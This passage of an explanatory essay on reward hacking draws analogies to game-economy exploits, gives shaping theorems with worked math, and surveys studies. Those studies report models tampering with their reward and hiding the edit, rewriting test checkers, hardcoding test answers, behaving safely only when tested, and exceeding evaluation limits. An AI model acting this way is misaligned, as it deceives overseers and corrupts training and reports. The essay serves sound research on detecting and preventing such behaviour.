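Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the robot's score from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, provided that the robot always cleans the same rooms. Any change that raises its score adds at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner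 is never worse off.

### What a proxy needs to be unhackable

That proviso is essential because Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable once the agent can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random. The only exceptions are when the proxy or the true reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or when the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

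The coding agent from the date problem can show this with two actions. It either attempts a real repair, which works nine times in ten, or adds lines that recognise the tested dates, which repairs nothing. Let p be the probability that it attempts the repair, and q the probability that the added lines get past the tests. If working repairs always pass and failed ones never do, then

True = 0.9p

Proxy = 0.9p + q(1 − p) = q + (0.9 − q)p

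Both rewards are straight lines in p. When q is below 0.9, both rise with p, so they are equivalent. When q is exactly 0.9, the proxy is flat and therefore trivial. When q is above 0.9, the proxy falls as p rises, so the agent can always score more by attempting fewer repairs. At q = 1, an agent that stops attempting repairs raises its average score from 0.9 to 1, while its share of working repairs drops from 0.9 to 0.

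The general proof also depends on linearity. In a longer task, a policy's average reward is a sum over every action in every situation, where each action's reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes it there. Both rewards are therefore linear in these frequencies. If the agent can adjust the frequencies a little in any direction, and the two rewards don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

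This is why the cleaning robot's second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, it scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5.

The result holds even if the agent uses only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. It fails for a finite list of policies, such as all those with no randomness. Skalse and colleagues argued that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding an exception for policies whose frequencies all lie on one line, as in the two-action example. But training shifts a language model's probabilities gradually, so developers are closer to the cases where the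 result holds than to a finite list.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy could exploit it, even if training never makes that change. The definition also ignores how large the loss is and how likely the policies are. Skalse and colleagues, who called their own definition "arguably too strict", gave the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward. That is enough to make the proxy hackable, even though no agent learning to wash dishes would find that policy.

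*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more forgiving definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this standard, a coding agent that repaired 25% of functions before training and 40% afterwards has not hacked its reward, even if 90% of its functions now pass the tests. Its developers would probably still describe the 50% that pass without being repaired as reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

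### Three hacks and three exploits

None of these definitions distinguishes between ways of getting the unwanted score. We can draw some categories for these from the history of game money, and a few old machine learning cases fit them reasonably well.

The best-known case resembles a price loop. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but without having to finish the race, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

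Like Habitat's doll traders, the boat repeated permitted moves, each of which earned the reward the designers had set. No step was faulty, and a full record of the points would have added up. The mistake was in the arrangement of the targets, which let the boat earn points faster by returning to them than by racing.

The comparison isn't exact. The doll traders put their profits into more dolls, so their money grew by a third on every trip. The boat couldn't spend its points and earned them at a steady rate. It also gave up nothing to get them. In that respect, circling the lagoon is more like farming, which game designers accept because they meant players to earn money that way. Circling counts as reward hacking only because OpenAI wanted the boat to finish the race, which the score did not measure.

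A closer match to a price loop comes from Q*bert, a game in which a character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, which tests hundreds of randomly altered copies of a policy in the game and blends the best into the next policy. One agent waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to earn an extra life. The agent did this over and over. Each time, it lost a life, gained one and ended up with more points, much as a doll trader came back from the pawn machine with no dolls and more tokens.

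The same researchers also found the equivalent of a duplication bug. Another agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. Instead of the second level starting, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers did not know why. According to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, human players have reproduced the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, which use software to enter precisely timed moves. Stepping on certain blocks before the level changes makes the level's ending repeat indefinitely, raising the score each time.

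In Q*bert, the end of a level is an authorised faucet set to award points once, so the extra points would count as duplicated if they were gold. New World had a very similar fault, which let players use code to collect the same quest reward repeatedly.

The agent was much less reliable than a human exploiter. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. The games differed only in how long the character stood still at the start. The highest-scoring policy in the published results averaged 263,242 points, about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. Policies from two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so they had evidently not learned to use the bug. The policy seems to have learned a sequence of moves that sometimes triggered the bug, whereas a player who understood it could have adjusted to the different starts.

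Reward tampering, which changes the reward channel, corresponds to a player editing their own balance. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares it to hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with agreeing with a user's politics, and then gave it access to a version of its own training code. The model had not been trained to tamper with this code, but it edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of them. A model without the earlier training in cheating never tampered in 100,000 trials. The experiment was deliberately artificial, since the researchers had rewarded dishonesty and told the model that it was in training.

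*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that program receives. The second kind has a precedent in Final Fantasy XIV, where the server accepted whatever amount of gil a player's machine reported. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that had to grasp an object but instead positioned itself between the object and the camera. The model that scored the robot worked as before, but the misleading image led it to score the robot as if it had grasped the object.

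A player who gives himself 200 billion gil changes one account, but an agent that tampers with the program by rewriting a grader may change the score of every later rollout, as if the player had rewritten the shops' price lists. The gil also stays in the account until the player spends it, while a score lasts only as a change to the policy.

Some cases fall between these categories. Everitt and colleagues describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run any code by making a specific sequence of moves. An agent could use it to set its own score, which would involve both a program fault, like the one in Q*bert, and an edited balance. Skalse and colleagues also considered the line between tampering and other reward hacking "somewhat imprecise", because a reward that depended on the condition of the grader as well as on the task could penalise tampering like any other unwanted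 behaviour.

Other cases have no counterpart among the money exploits. Kotaku describes a program that played Tetris for a high score and paused the game just before the last piece would have ended it. The pause earned no points and only prevented a loss.

### Paying an agent for getting closer

Mathematics helps more with loops than with the other categories, at least when developers create the loops by accident while trying to speed up training. An agent rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so developers often add small rewards for progress, which is known as shaping.

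Shaping can go wrong in the same way as Habitat's prices. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 paper in which Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a football robot that gets an extra reward for getting the ball and may learn to keep touching it without ever trying to score.

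The bicycle's problem is easiest to see in a straight corridor. Suppose the agent earns +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back. A round trip of one step forward and one step back earns 1, so after a hundred round trips the agent has earned 100 and is back where it started. If each step back earns −1 instead, a round trip earns 1 − 1 = 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, and in the corridor it is just the agent's position. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

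F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, and one that arrives two steps later counts γ² times as much. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policy is best, whatever potentials the developers choose.

To see why, add up F along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ, discounting each term:

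[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), and the third contributes −γ²Φ(s₂), which cancel as well. Every potential in the middle of the path disappears in this way, and the sum collapses like a telescope to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Only the terms for the first and last states are left. The agent has no control over where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the task continues forever, the last state's term shrinks towards zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, developers have to set the potential of every final state to zero, a condition that *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) makes explicit. Otherwise an agent could collect extra reward by finishing in a state with a high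 potential. Under these conditions, shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it can't change how the policies rank.

As a numerical example, suppose the goal in the corridor is five steps away and worth 10, and γ is 0.99. The table gives the total discounted reward for an agent that walks straight to the goal and for one that paces forever, one step forward and one step back.

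| Added reward | Walks to the goal | Paces forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 | 0.00 |
| +1 forward, 0 back | 14.51 | 50.25 |
| +1 forward, −1 back | 14.51 | 0.50 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is minus the distance to the goal | 14.61 | 5.00 |

When the rewards are +1 and 0, pacing is worth more than three times as much as reaching the goal, but with +1 and −1 it is worth almost nothing. A small gain remains because each penalty comes a step after the bonus and so counts for slightly less. In the last row, pacing earns 5, but walking to the goal also earns exactly 5 more than it did without shaping, so the advantage of walking is 9.61, as in the first row.

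Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Developers can rule this out only if they know more about the environment they are using. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that knowing which moves are impossible usually isn't enough. They compared potentials with those in physics. The potential energy a hiker gains by climbing depends only on the heights of the start and the finish, so a hiker who returns to the start gains none.

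*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a result that two rewards put every policy in the same order only if they differ by potential-based shaping, by multiplication by a positive number, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, the only nontrivial proxies that an agent free to choose any policy can't hack are therefore the true reward and versions of it changed in these ways.

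### A market without profitable loops

A potential is like a single price list that everybody uses for both buying and selling. A trader who buys dolls at 75 tokens and can sell them only at 75 makes no money by carrying them across town, and any longer series of trades that ends with the original goods also ends with the original money. Parr states the same condition for shaping without discounting: the added rewards around any cycle must sum to zero. Habitat's prices could not fit on a single list because a doll had two prices, 75 and 100 tokens.

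Game designers need only a weaker rule, that nobody can resell an item for more than it cost. Shops can then buy goods back at a discount, so a player who keeps buying and reselling loses money, which does no harm. For an agent, though, a loop that loses reward can be harmful. Suppose a robot earns +1 for each step towards its goal and −2 for each step away, and has to go back three steps for a tool that would add 2 to its final reward. Ignoring discounting, the robot loses 6 on the way to the tool and earns 3 on the way back. That net loss of 3 is more than the tool adds, so the robot does better without it. If each step away were −1 instead, the detour would net zero and fetching the tool would be worthwhile.

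The market rule also fails if players can convert goods into one another, as they apparently did with Ultima Online's cloth and bandages. A potential avoids this problem because it assigns a number to the whole state. If the state includes what the agent is carrying, holding cloth and holding bandages are different states with their own potentials, and the cancellation works for any route between them.

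But the theorem covers only the reward that developers add, and can't fix a main reward that is wrong. In CoastRunners, the main reward was the points for hitting targets. If OpenAI had added a potential based on progress around the course, circling the lagoon and racing would have gained the same amount, and circling would still have scored higher by the same margin. To change the result, OpenAI would have needed to replace the points with a reward for finishing. A potential could then have guided the boat around the track without creating a new loop.

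### Reward has no total to check

A conservation check works on money because an operator can calculate what the total should be and compare it with a count. Reward has no such expected total because it is not conserved. The grader creates each reward of 1 rather than taking it from a fixed supply, and training is supposed to make the total rise. If the coding agent's average reward goes from 0.25 to 0.75, it may have learned to repair three times as many functions or to recognise the test dates. The reward records balance and look the same in both cases.

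*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that an agent can't reliably do well without some assumption about what kinds of corruption are possible. Any set of observed rewards could be accurate, or a fault in the channel could be producing them from true rewards that are exactly the reverse. The agent observes the same rewards in both cases, but a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. In the paper's example, a robot gets a high reward for standing in the shower, which is a good policy if the reward is real and a bad one if the shower has corrupted it.

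If a grader can award at most 100 points, a score of 150 proves that something has gone wrong. But in an example Anthropic published, the model altered its reward to always be a perfect 100, which excellent work could also have earned. Developers can also check for conservation by comparing the scores the grader issued with the scores the training program used. This would catch an agent that edited a stored score on the way. It would miss the CoastRunners boat, the Q*bert bug and the special-cased dates, because in each case the unwanted score was already there when the program first reported it.

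Hacked reward does have one effect that resembles inflation. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the two that passed each scored 0.75 above the average reward. If four of the failures had also passed, by recognising the dates, the average would have been 0.75, and an honest repair would have scored only 0.25 above it. The update would have reinforced each honest repair a third as strongly, much as copied gold reduces what everyone else's savings can buy. But a rising average is not a warning sign in training, because honest improvement raises it too.

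To tell the two apart, developers need a second measure of the outcome, such as running the repaired functions on a thousand dates that the agent has never seen. If 75% of the functions pass the original tests and only 25% handle the new dates, then the agent was wrongly rewarded for about half of all the functions. An operator's two totals have to agree by arithmetic, but these two percentages agree only if both tests measure what the developers care about. The new dates are also a proxy, so if the developers start to reward the agent for handling them correctly, they will need a third set to check whether it is still repairing functions.

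## How trained agents find exploits

Training can only reinforce what an agent does in a rollout. Even if a coding agent could pass every task by editing the test files, training can't reinforce that exploit until the agent tries it in a rollout.

Suppose that each rollout has the same small chance, p, of hitting an exploit, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N rollouts hits it is

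1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each rollout has a one in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one rollout finds it is 63% after 100,000 rollouts and 95% after 300,000. The same arithmetic applies to a crowd of players who each try unusual things.

A long clean record is weaker evidence that a model won't cheat than it seems. In Anthropic's tampering experiment, the model with no earlier training in cheating never tampered in 100,000 trials, but a model with a one in 100,000 chance of tampering per trial would still get that result 37% of the time. The model that had practised milder cheating tampered about once in 730 trials. At that rate, 2,200 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

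More rollouts don't help much in finding an exploit that involves opening the test files if the policy almost never opens them. The chance per rollout may be one in a billion, and running the same policy on the same tasks again doesn't change it. A crowd of players has no single chance of finding an exploit, because some players have habits that the others lack.

### From a rare hit to a habit

Once a rollout has hit an exploit, the update makes the exploit more likely, but very slowly at first. A policy with only two actions is enough to show why. From here on, let p be the probability that the policy uses the exploit instead of making an honest attempt. A single parameter, θ, sets it:

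p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. Let Δ be how much more reward the exploit earns on average than an honest attempt. The average reward over all rollouts is then pΔ higher than the average for honest attempts.

In the policy gradient formula, with step size α, a rollout that uses the exploit has a reward (1 − p)Δ above the average and a direction term of 1 − p. When a rollout is honest, its reward is pΔ below the average and the direction term is −p. The two minus signs cancel, so honest rollouts push θ up as well. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

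average change in θ = α[p(1 − p)²Δ + (1 − p)p²Δ] = αΔp(1 − p)

Because p changes by p(1 − p) times the change in θ,

average change in p = αΔp²(1 − p)²

The exploit spreads slowly at first because training has few chances to reinforce it while it is rare, and because a probability near zero barely changes when θ does. The table shows how many updates the exploit needs to spread if αΔ is 0.1.

| Exploit's share of rollouts | Updates needed |
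|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | about 9,050 |
| From 1% to 10% | about 950 |
| From 10% to 90% | about 270 |

The exploit appears in less than 1% of rollouts for almost 90% of this time. A developer who read 50 rollouts at the halfway point would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Yet its share later rises from 10% of rollouts to 90% in less than 3% of the total time.

Some training methods shorten the slow start. GRPO, a popular policy gradient method, takes the difference between each rollout's reward and the average for a group of rollouts of the same task, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. As a result, a lone success among failures changes the policy more. In the two-action model, this lowers both exponents from 2 to 1.5, so the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about three times as long as the rise from 1% to 10%, instead of nearly ten times.

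How fast an exploit spreads also depends on Δ. If honest attempts nearly always pass, the exploit earns little extra reward, and training barely spreads it even after a rollout finds it. It spreads much faster on tasks the agent usually fails, because there it earns far more than an honest attempt.

### What happens in real training runs

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task for observing how agents find exploits. The agent has to combine given numbers into a target number, using each exactly once. It can edit two files, one that holds the puzzle and its answer and one that checks the answer. Training rewarded the agent when the check passed. The researchers separately calculated whether the answer solved the original puzzle, but did not use that result in training.

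Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat. The researchers then showed models about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the check, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. That was enough to make several models cheat that had not done so before. Their cheating rate was near zero when reinforcement learning started but rose sharply within 100 steps, and in two of them it peaked at 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

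In the two-action model, those examples raised the starting value of p. The researchers tested this more directly by giving three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The models given 5% cheats were consistently the slowest to start cheating, as the formula predicts.

The formula does worse at predicting where the rate of cheating levels off. It predicts that the rate will approach 100% for every exploit with a positive Δ. One of the three models reached about 80% whatever the mixture, but the other two levelled off at 19% and 40% after the 5% mixture and at roughly 45–52% after the others. Real policies have far more than two actions, and Δ shrinks if the agent gets better at honest work.

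Δ can also start out negative. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained two small models on programming problems and gave them write access that they could use to cheat. For roughly the first 10 training steps, the models tried to cheat and failed. They then went back to solving problems honestly until about step 25, when they started cheating again, this time successfully. The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model. The models apparently learned from the honest work what a passing answer looks like, which made their later cheating more effective.

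A group at IBM set up four "vulnerability games", training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model graded its own answers and the researchers audited the grades only occasionally, so the model learned to report that it was right regardless of its answer. In another, the writing style of a request hinted at whether it was a safety test, and the model learned to behave safely only during tests. A third game scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text, and a fourth stored the score in a field that the model could edit.

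According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found the first two exploits by chance, were rewarded, and then used them more. In the summary game, cheating earned reward from the beginning, so learning to cheat didn't depend on a lucky rollout. The researchers tracked how many steps a new exploit took to become a model's usual move, but the article doesn't give the counts. It therefore supports the order of events in the two-action model but can't confirm the long, slow start.

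The IBM group found that exploits can also spread between models. A "student" model cheated more after training on the output of a model that had learned to cheat, much as o4-mini's examples affected the models in *Countdown-Code*. Those examples also influenced how a model cheated. A model that had seen them almost always rewrote the checking file, while one that had learned to cheat from reward alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Agents can also pass findings directly to one another, as they did in a July 2026 OpenAI incident that Rogero describes.

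Selecting for high scores can spread an exploit without any training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents large programming tasks with some tests the agents could see and others they couldn't. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A search program called AIDE prompted the agent for successive versions and favored whichever scored best on the visible tests.

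One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In another, the agent had used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected it over the real compiler based on the visible score alone, without any change to the agent's parameters.

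### Exploits that a model works out

The Q*bert agent first found its exploit by luck, hopping around until the platforms began to blink, but language models can often find one by reasoning.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine and couldn't, because that copy was newer than the fix. It inferred from this one failed experiment, without needing thousands of random attempts, that somebody had already fixed the bug. This pushed it towards searching for the published fix instead of writing one.

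A model that can identify its target can also try several ways to reach it. The developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next knew that agents could sometimes find the correct repair in a project's stored history. Later in training, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), agents also tried to reconnect their copy of the project to GitHub or download the history with other tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that recovered solutions from files left over from building the software or looked them up online. The model's developers also found many exploits that they had not noticed during training.

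A model can reason about an exploit before using it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers trained a model with three families of exploit available and repeatedly probed its reasoning about each. The model began using an exploit 12 to 17 training steps after its score for reasoning about that exploit rose.

Reasoning raises p in the search formula, sometimes enormously. If a model thinks of a working exploit in one attempt out of 20, developers have a 95% chance of seeing it within about 60 rollouts. If it does so in one attempt out of 100,000, they need about 300,000 rollouts for the same chance. What the model already knows then matters much more than the number of rollouts, which is what Simpson's argument about Ultima Online's crowd would lead us to watch.

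### Rediscovering real loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether language models could find loopholes in rules that people had already exploited. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers made 32 of them by taking real regulations, on matters such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

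The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second model translates the plan into actions and calculates the result. Nobody asks the model to find a loophole, but when a plan succeeds by exploiting one, the software adds a rule against it, and the model has to find another way to score well. Because the plans follow the rules as written, these exploits are more like Habitat's doll trading than copied gold.

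On the 32 real regulations, the trained model found an average of 61% of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. Four other models found between 46% and 52% after the same training. The researchers used another language model to judge whether plans matched amendments, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test cases.

Training added only about 7 percentage points to the share of loopholes the model found. The untrained model found 54% when the researchers sampled the same number of plans from it. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, finding 61% of the loopholes compared with 52%.

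The model may also have remembered some of the loopholes, since those in the real regulations had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents that it could have read in its original training. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten removed amendments. It recommended taking only hand luggage and buying "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a longer journey and gets off at the connection, as travellers have done for years. A player in Ultima Online's first months had no comparable record of that game's faults to draw on.

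Varying its plans helped the model find loopholes, as variety helps players find exploits. When the researchers made the plans less random on three of the real regulations, the share of loopholes the model found fell from 70% to 57%.

### Whether more capable models hack more

If models can work out exploits, better models should find more of them. The evidence is mixed on whether better models also use exploits more often.

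*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on repairs to real software and 54% in another. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

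The wording of the instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. On one set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when the researchers told it to stop and report any faulty test.

*SpecBench*, by contrast, found more reward hacking in weaker models. Zhao and colleagues measured it as the gap between an agent's scores on the visible and hidden tests. But deliberate exploits like the compiler's table were rare. More often, an agent had written what many developers would call unfinished software, with features that worked separately but failed in combination. For example, a database program might join two tables or group rows correctly but fail when a query required both.

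The two benchmarks also differ in whether a model can pass honestly. No honest solution passes *ImpossibleBench*, so a stronger model's extra skill can only help it cheat. In *SpecBench* a correct program passes every test, and a stronger model is more likely to write one. In terms of the earlier formula, greater ability reduces Δ on tasks the model can do honestly and makes exploits easier to find on tasks it can't.

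In other comparisons, the results vary by developer. Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how far models' scores fell when the models could no longer look up known fixes. On the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, the drop was under 1 percentage point for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such increase. Cursor competes with these companies, but Jain reported the largest drop, 20.7 points, for Cursor's own model, which makes a slanted comparison less likely.

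METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate how long a task can take a person before the model's success rate on it falls to 50%. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

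The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in cheating across developers. Its tests ask models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems, within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to go outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training substantially affect how often it cheats. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this conclusion. It compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and the one trained with reinforcement learning hacked far more often.

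A model's capability therefore seems to predict which exploits it can find better than it predicts how often the model will use them. Rogero, who reviewed several of the same studies, also found mixed results on how often models hack, but concluded that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

### AI agents inside games

In *Measuring Inflation within Virtual Economies using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Stephens and Exton proposed using learning agents to test a game's economy before players arrived. They built a small game in which adventurer agents fought monsters for materials and craftsman agents turned the materials into swords. Both were rewarded for making money.

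After training the agents, the researchers ran the game and recorded the swords' sale prices. Prices rose overall but dipped after about ten hours of simulated time. The paper reports no duplication exploit, and the agents had little chance of finding one. They could choose where to travel, how to fight, what to make and what to charge, but they couldn't crash the server or send it two requests at once. Agents limited to buying and selling might have found a price loop, but not most of the software faults that let players copy money.

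SpaceMolt, an online space game that opened in 2026, gives AI agents more freedom. Language models play it as traders, miners and explorers by sending commands to the server. In *Behind the Scenes*, cahaseler (2026), one of the game's developers, reports that more than 700 players are active at any time and that bugs in core systems surface "within minutes". A fix can follow in under an hour.

That is quick even by human players' standards, but it mostly measures how soon someone runs into a broken feature. An agent can find a bug without looking for one, for example when it can't sell its cargo. The agents also often report bugs that don't exist.

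SpaceMolt's *Welcome to AI Tech Debt* (2026) sorts more than 300 bug fixes from six weeks of play. The largest group fixed bugs caused by operations that overlapped in time, the kind of bug that lets players copy items in other games. In another case, a player sent 2,300 distress calls in a short period. Each call created about 25 rescue missions for nearby players, and the server ran out of memory.

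Neither post reports a money exploit or duplicated goods. This is only weak evidence that the agents found none, since human players often kept such exploits secret for months. The agents may also have had little reason to repeat a profitable bug, since nobody was training them on their in-game profits.

In August 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue found a duplication exploit in NetHack, a dungeon adventure that people play on public servers with shared leaderboards. Thacker had asked the model to look for bugs. He explains in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* that he wanted to imitate a friend who used NetHack's annual tournament to show off bugs. Within a few hours, the model had found a way to crash the game at any moment.

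The crash was a number overflow. NetHack could store the width of the player's text window only up to 32,767 columns, and larger numbers wrapped round to negative ones. A width of 65,529 became

65,529 − 65,536 = −7

The game then set aside too little memory for the window and wrote past the end of that memory. Changing the width to 65,529 columns and back reliably crashed the game.

A crash was valuable because NetHack saves each dungeon level in its own file, separately from the general state of the game, which includes what the character carries. When a character leaves a level, the game saves the level first and the general state afterwards. Thacker dropped an item, went down the stairs and crashed the game between the two saves.

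| Record | Last saved | Where it puts the item |
|---|---|---|
| Level file | After the drop | On the floor |
| General state | Before the drop | In the character's inventory |

When the game recovered, it combined the two records, and Thacker had two of the item. This is the same fault as in the interrupted payment from Ann to Ben, and an atomic save would have prevented it. Thacker used the fault to copy wands that grant wishes, which can produce almost any other item in the game.

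Much of this depended on Thacker, who chose the game, asked for bugs, knew that a crash could be useful and carried out the whole sequence on the live server. His friend had wondered a year earlier whether the window's dimensions might cause trouble. The model contributed the ability to find deep faults in a program's code, which Thacker said he lacked. So the episode is good evidence that a current model can find a duplication exploit quickly when it searches for one. It doesn't show whether training would have spread the exploit, because nobody was rewarding the model for its NetHack score.

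The server announces wishes in a public chat channel, where other players saw far too many of them and alerted the developers. The developers fixed the crash before Thacker could copy the crystals that would have raised his score fastest. Their first patch could be bypassed, so they released a second. By then he had enough wishes and magic scrolls to summon hundreds of krakens and kill them for experience. This took him to the top of the leaderboard with 29,926,212 points, and the server's operators let the score stand.

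## Whether models seek reward as players seek gold

The spread inference assumes that reward motivates a trained model as gold motivates a player. A player who copies gold usually knows that the bug is unintended, and may hold back if he expects a ban. It is less clear that a model wants reward, knows when a flaw in the reward is unintended, or expects a penalty for exploiting it.

### Why reward need not become a goal

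Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward doesn't generally make the agent pursue reward. If somebody trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens whatever in the robot's policy led to the press, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner saw no reason for it to start pressing the button, because training had never strengthened a tendency to aim for button presses. A robot that aims to clear up trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would reinforce button-pressing over clearing trash.

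The policy gradient formula fits this account, because an agent can improve under it without knowing that reward exists.

A case from OpenAI shows that a model can learn behavior that earns reward without seeking reward. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI traced this to a reward model it had built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. Training made the mentions more common, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train further models. A model could pick up this habit without knowing that mentioning goblins raised its score.

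Turner argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself. He was replying to the objection that selecting for high reward should eventually produce agents that pursue it. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that seek reward, the goal or red things will all score the same. He also pointed to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care chiefly about doing so.

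Turner limited his argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan using a model of the world. A program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, cites the commenter gwern, who thought reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

### How training could still produce reward-seeking

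Turner did not rule out agents that care about reward, but he expected them to care about it weakly, alongside stronger aims. He mentioned two conditions that might make them care more, and both apply to today's language models.

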